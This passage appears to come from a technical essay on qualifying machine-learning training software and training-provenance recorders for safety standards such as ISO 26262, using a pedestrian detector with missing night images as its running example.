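| Wrong dataset version | no | yes, if somebody compares the dataset's digest | no | probably, with enough night scenes |
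| Weights altered after signing | yes | yes, because the digest differs | no | only if testers receive the altered file and the change affects their scenes |
| Poisoned labels | no | no | no | only if the scenes include people in yellow coats |

The first two failures would look much the same to a tester, because in both cases the detector misses too many pedestrians at night. The digest in the attestation distinguishes them. If it is the digest of version 3.2, the engineer's old path explains the misses and the software may be working correctly. If it is the digest of version 3.3, the supplier should look for a fault in the software.

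Testing could catch all four failures, but only if the testers choose suitable scenes. The vans deliver after dark, so the testers would obviously film at night, but they have no particular reason to film people in yellow coats unless they already suspect an attack. Someone reviewing a sample of the labels would be more likely to notice the missing boxes.

The most harmful mistakes may also be in parts of the process that a narrow qualification leaves out. Tran and Dang's comparison exposed 17 faults. The one with the largest effect was in a program that gave the model clinical text in a generic chat layout instead of the one the model had already been trained on. Correcting this changed the error on unseen examples by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic faults. Qualifying the framework alone would have missed it, because it was in the project's own data preparation.

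### How a training record helps with qualification

ISO 26262 allows a user to qualify a tool through increased confidence from use, but the user has to know which version and settings they used before. Suppose the supplier has records of 60 earlier runs, 15 of them with release 5.1 of the image library, and only six of those 15 used night images. The other 54 runs provide almost no evidence about how release 5.1 handles night images, but without the records the supplier might have counted all 60.

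Even a long history of use is weak evidence against silent faults, because users don't report problems they haven't noticed. Of the 31 silent PyTorch bugs in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 74% had been in the software for more than three years, despite its wide use. A record of past use is stronger evidence against crashes, which users rarely miss.

A training record also makes it easier to compare two sets of training tools. Both must start from the same weights and use the same data and settings, including values that a framework would otherwise set by default. Tran and Dang fixed these details in a shared specification. Before training, both programs calculated the same error for the unmodified model to six decimal places. Tran and Dang then compared the programs at 42 points during training and found an average difference of 0.134%.

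They concede that they can't say how small this difference is because they did not measure how much one program's results vary between random seeds. They estimate that running the second program costs about as much as running the first. But some of the most useful comparisons don't need a second training run. Comparing the unmodified model's error takes only minutes, and comparing a few prepared examples would have exposed the mistake in the chat layout. For the detector, engineers could have two loaders list the numbers of the images they pass to the model. The list from release 5.1 would be missing 31,000 images.

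Engineers can also compare a single training step. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs the same model and data through a training program on several GPUs and a simpler one on a single device, then compares the models' internal values. It detected 11 known and 3 new silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a framework for training large language models. One of the bugs took 4,000 training steps, or more than six hours, to change the training error by 3%.

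Both methods must distinguish faults from ordinary rounding differences. Jiang and colleagues estimate the rounding differences by changing the reference program's inputs very slightly and measuring the effect. Wen and colleagues reject a step if its deviation is more than four times the measured noise. In a review of three models on three frameworks, runs without a known defect deviated by up to 3.44 times the noise, while steps that failed because of a known defect deviated by at least 4.35 times. The limit separated the two groups only narrowly, so a slightly milder defect could have passed.

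A comparison is useful only to the extent that the two sets of tools are independent. Tran and Dang also controlled their second framework from six programming languages, but all six used the same arithmetic code. They count this as one test of the arithmetic, though using six languages did expose faults in memory management and scheduling. They also cite a 1986 experiment in which separately written programs contained related errors.

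Training the detector in both PyTorch and TensorFlow would not reveal the missing night images if both programs opened the images with release 5.1. An assessor can check for this by comparing the package lists in the two training records before treating the runs as independent.

Once somebody discovers a fault, the record helps the supplier find the affected models. Tambon and colleagues noted the faulty and corrected versions for the bugs they studied, and a supplier could search its records for those versions. The search has to include the libraries beneath the framework, since they contained 27 of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found. If the records name only the framework, the supplier may miss many of the affected models.

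Training settings can narrow the search further. In one model that Wen and colleagues checked, some weights received eight times the correct adjustment signal when the software split the calculation across eight GPUs. A supplier that had never used this setting could rule out this error in its own models.

For the remaining models, the supplier can repeat the run with only the faulty library replaced, much as Rivera-Landos and colleagues compared PyTorch before and after a fix. The supplier should do several runs with each version, because runs with the same version would also differ a little. It would then know to withdraw the detectors that show a clear difference in night-time misses between versions.

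### Qualifying the software that writes the record

All these uses depend on the recording software being correct. Suppose the laboratory's recorder takes the image library's version from a lock file, which lists 5.0, although the program has loaded 5.1 from another folder. The recorder signs the wrong entry, and nobody notices. When the library's developers announce the fault in 5.1, the supplier searches its records for that version, doesn't find the affected detector, and leaves it in service.

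Under ISO 26262, this recorder has a tool impact of TI2 if the safety case relies on its record, because a wrong entry can allow an error to go undetected. This applies even though the recorder cannot change the detector's weights. If engineers used the record only to find old experiments, it would be reasonable to treat the recorder as needing no qualification.

The need for qualification depends on who checks each entry. An analyst who recomputes the dataset's digest from an independent copy will catch a wrong digest, which supports a TD1 rating and therefore TCL1. If nobody else can find out which library version the program loaded, TD3 is more realistic for that entry, which means TCL3.

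The aviation rules seem to work against substituting provenance for tool qualification. The recorder would normally fall under criterion 3. If a developer used the training record as a reason not to qualify the trainer, the recorder would arguably move to the stricter criterion 2, because its output would then justify skipping other work. At the two highest software levels, it would then need the more demanding TQL-4 instead of TQL-5. Even with a qualified recorder, the developer would still have no evidence that the trainer worked correctly.

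For the runway sign classifier, Dmitriev and colleagues wrote a tool called DataTrace, which manages the links between data requirements and tagged images and charts how many images cover each requirement. They still reviewed a sample of the images by hand, and planned to qualify their data traceability tools to streamline this review. If DataTrace counted rainy images as snowy ones, for example, the chart would show good coverage of snow when there was little, and a reviewer could notice the mistake only by looking at the images.

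A recorder should be much easier to qualify than a trainer because testers know what the record should contain. They can compute a digest with a separate program, install a known version of a library, or deliberately start a job with the wrong dataset, and then check whether the record is correct. Codethink similarly planted faults in its construction service to show that its safeguards worked. Wen and colleagues also plant faults to test some of their checks, and these checks pass only if they catch the fault. If a check can't complete its comparison, they record the result as inconclusive, never as a pass.

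Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that training frameworks could eventually become "safe trainers" that produce verifiable evidence about the training they perform. This evidence could include details that an outside recorder cannot capture, such as which images reached the model. But the trainer and the recorder would then be part of the same software, where one fault could affect both. If the image library wrote its list of images before it skipped the dark ones, the list would contain all 150,000, including the ones the model never received. To catch the fault, a separate piece of code would have to identify the images as they entered the model.
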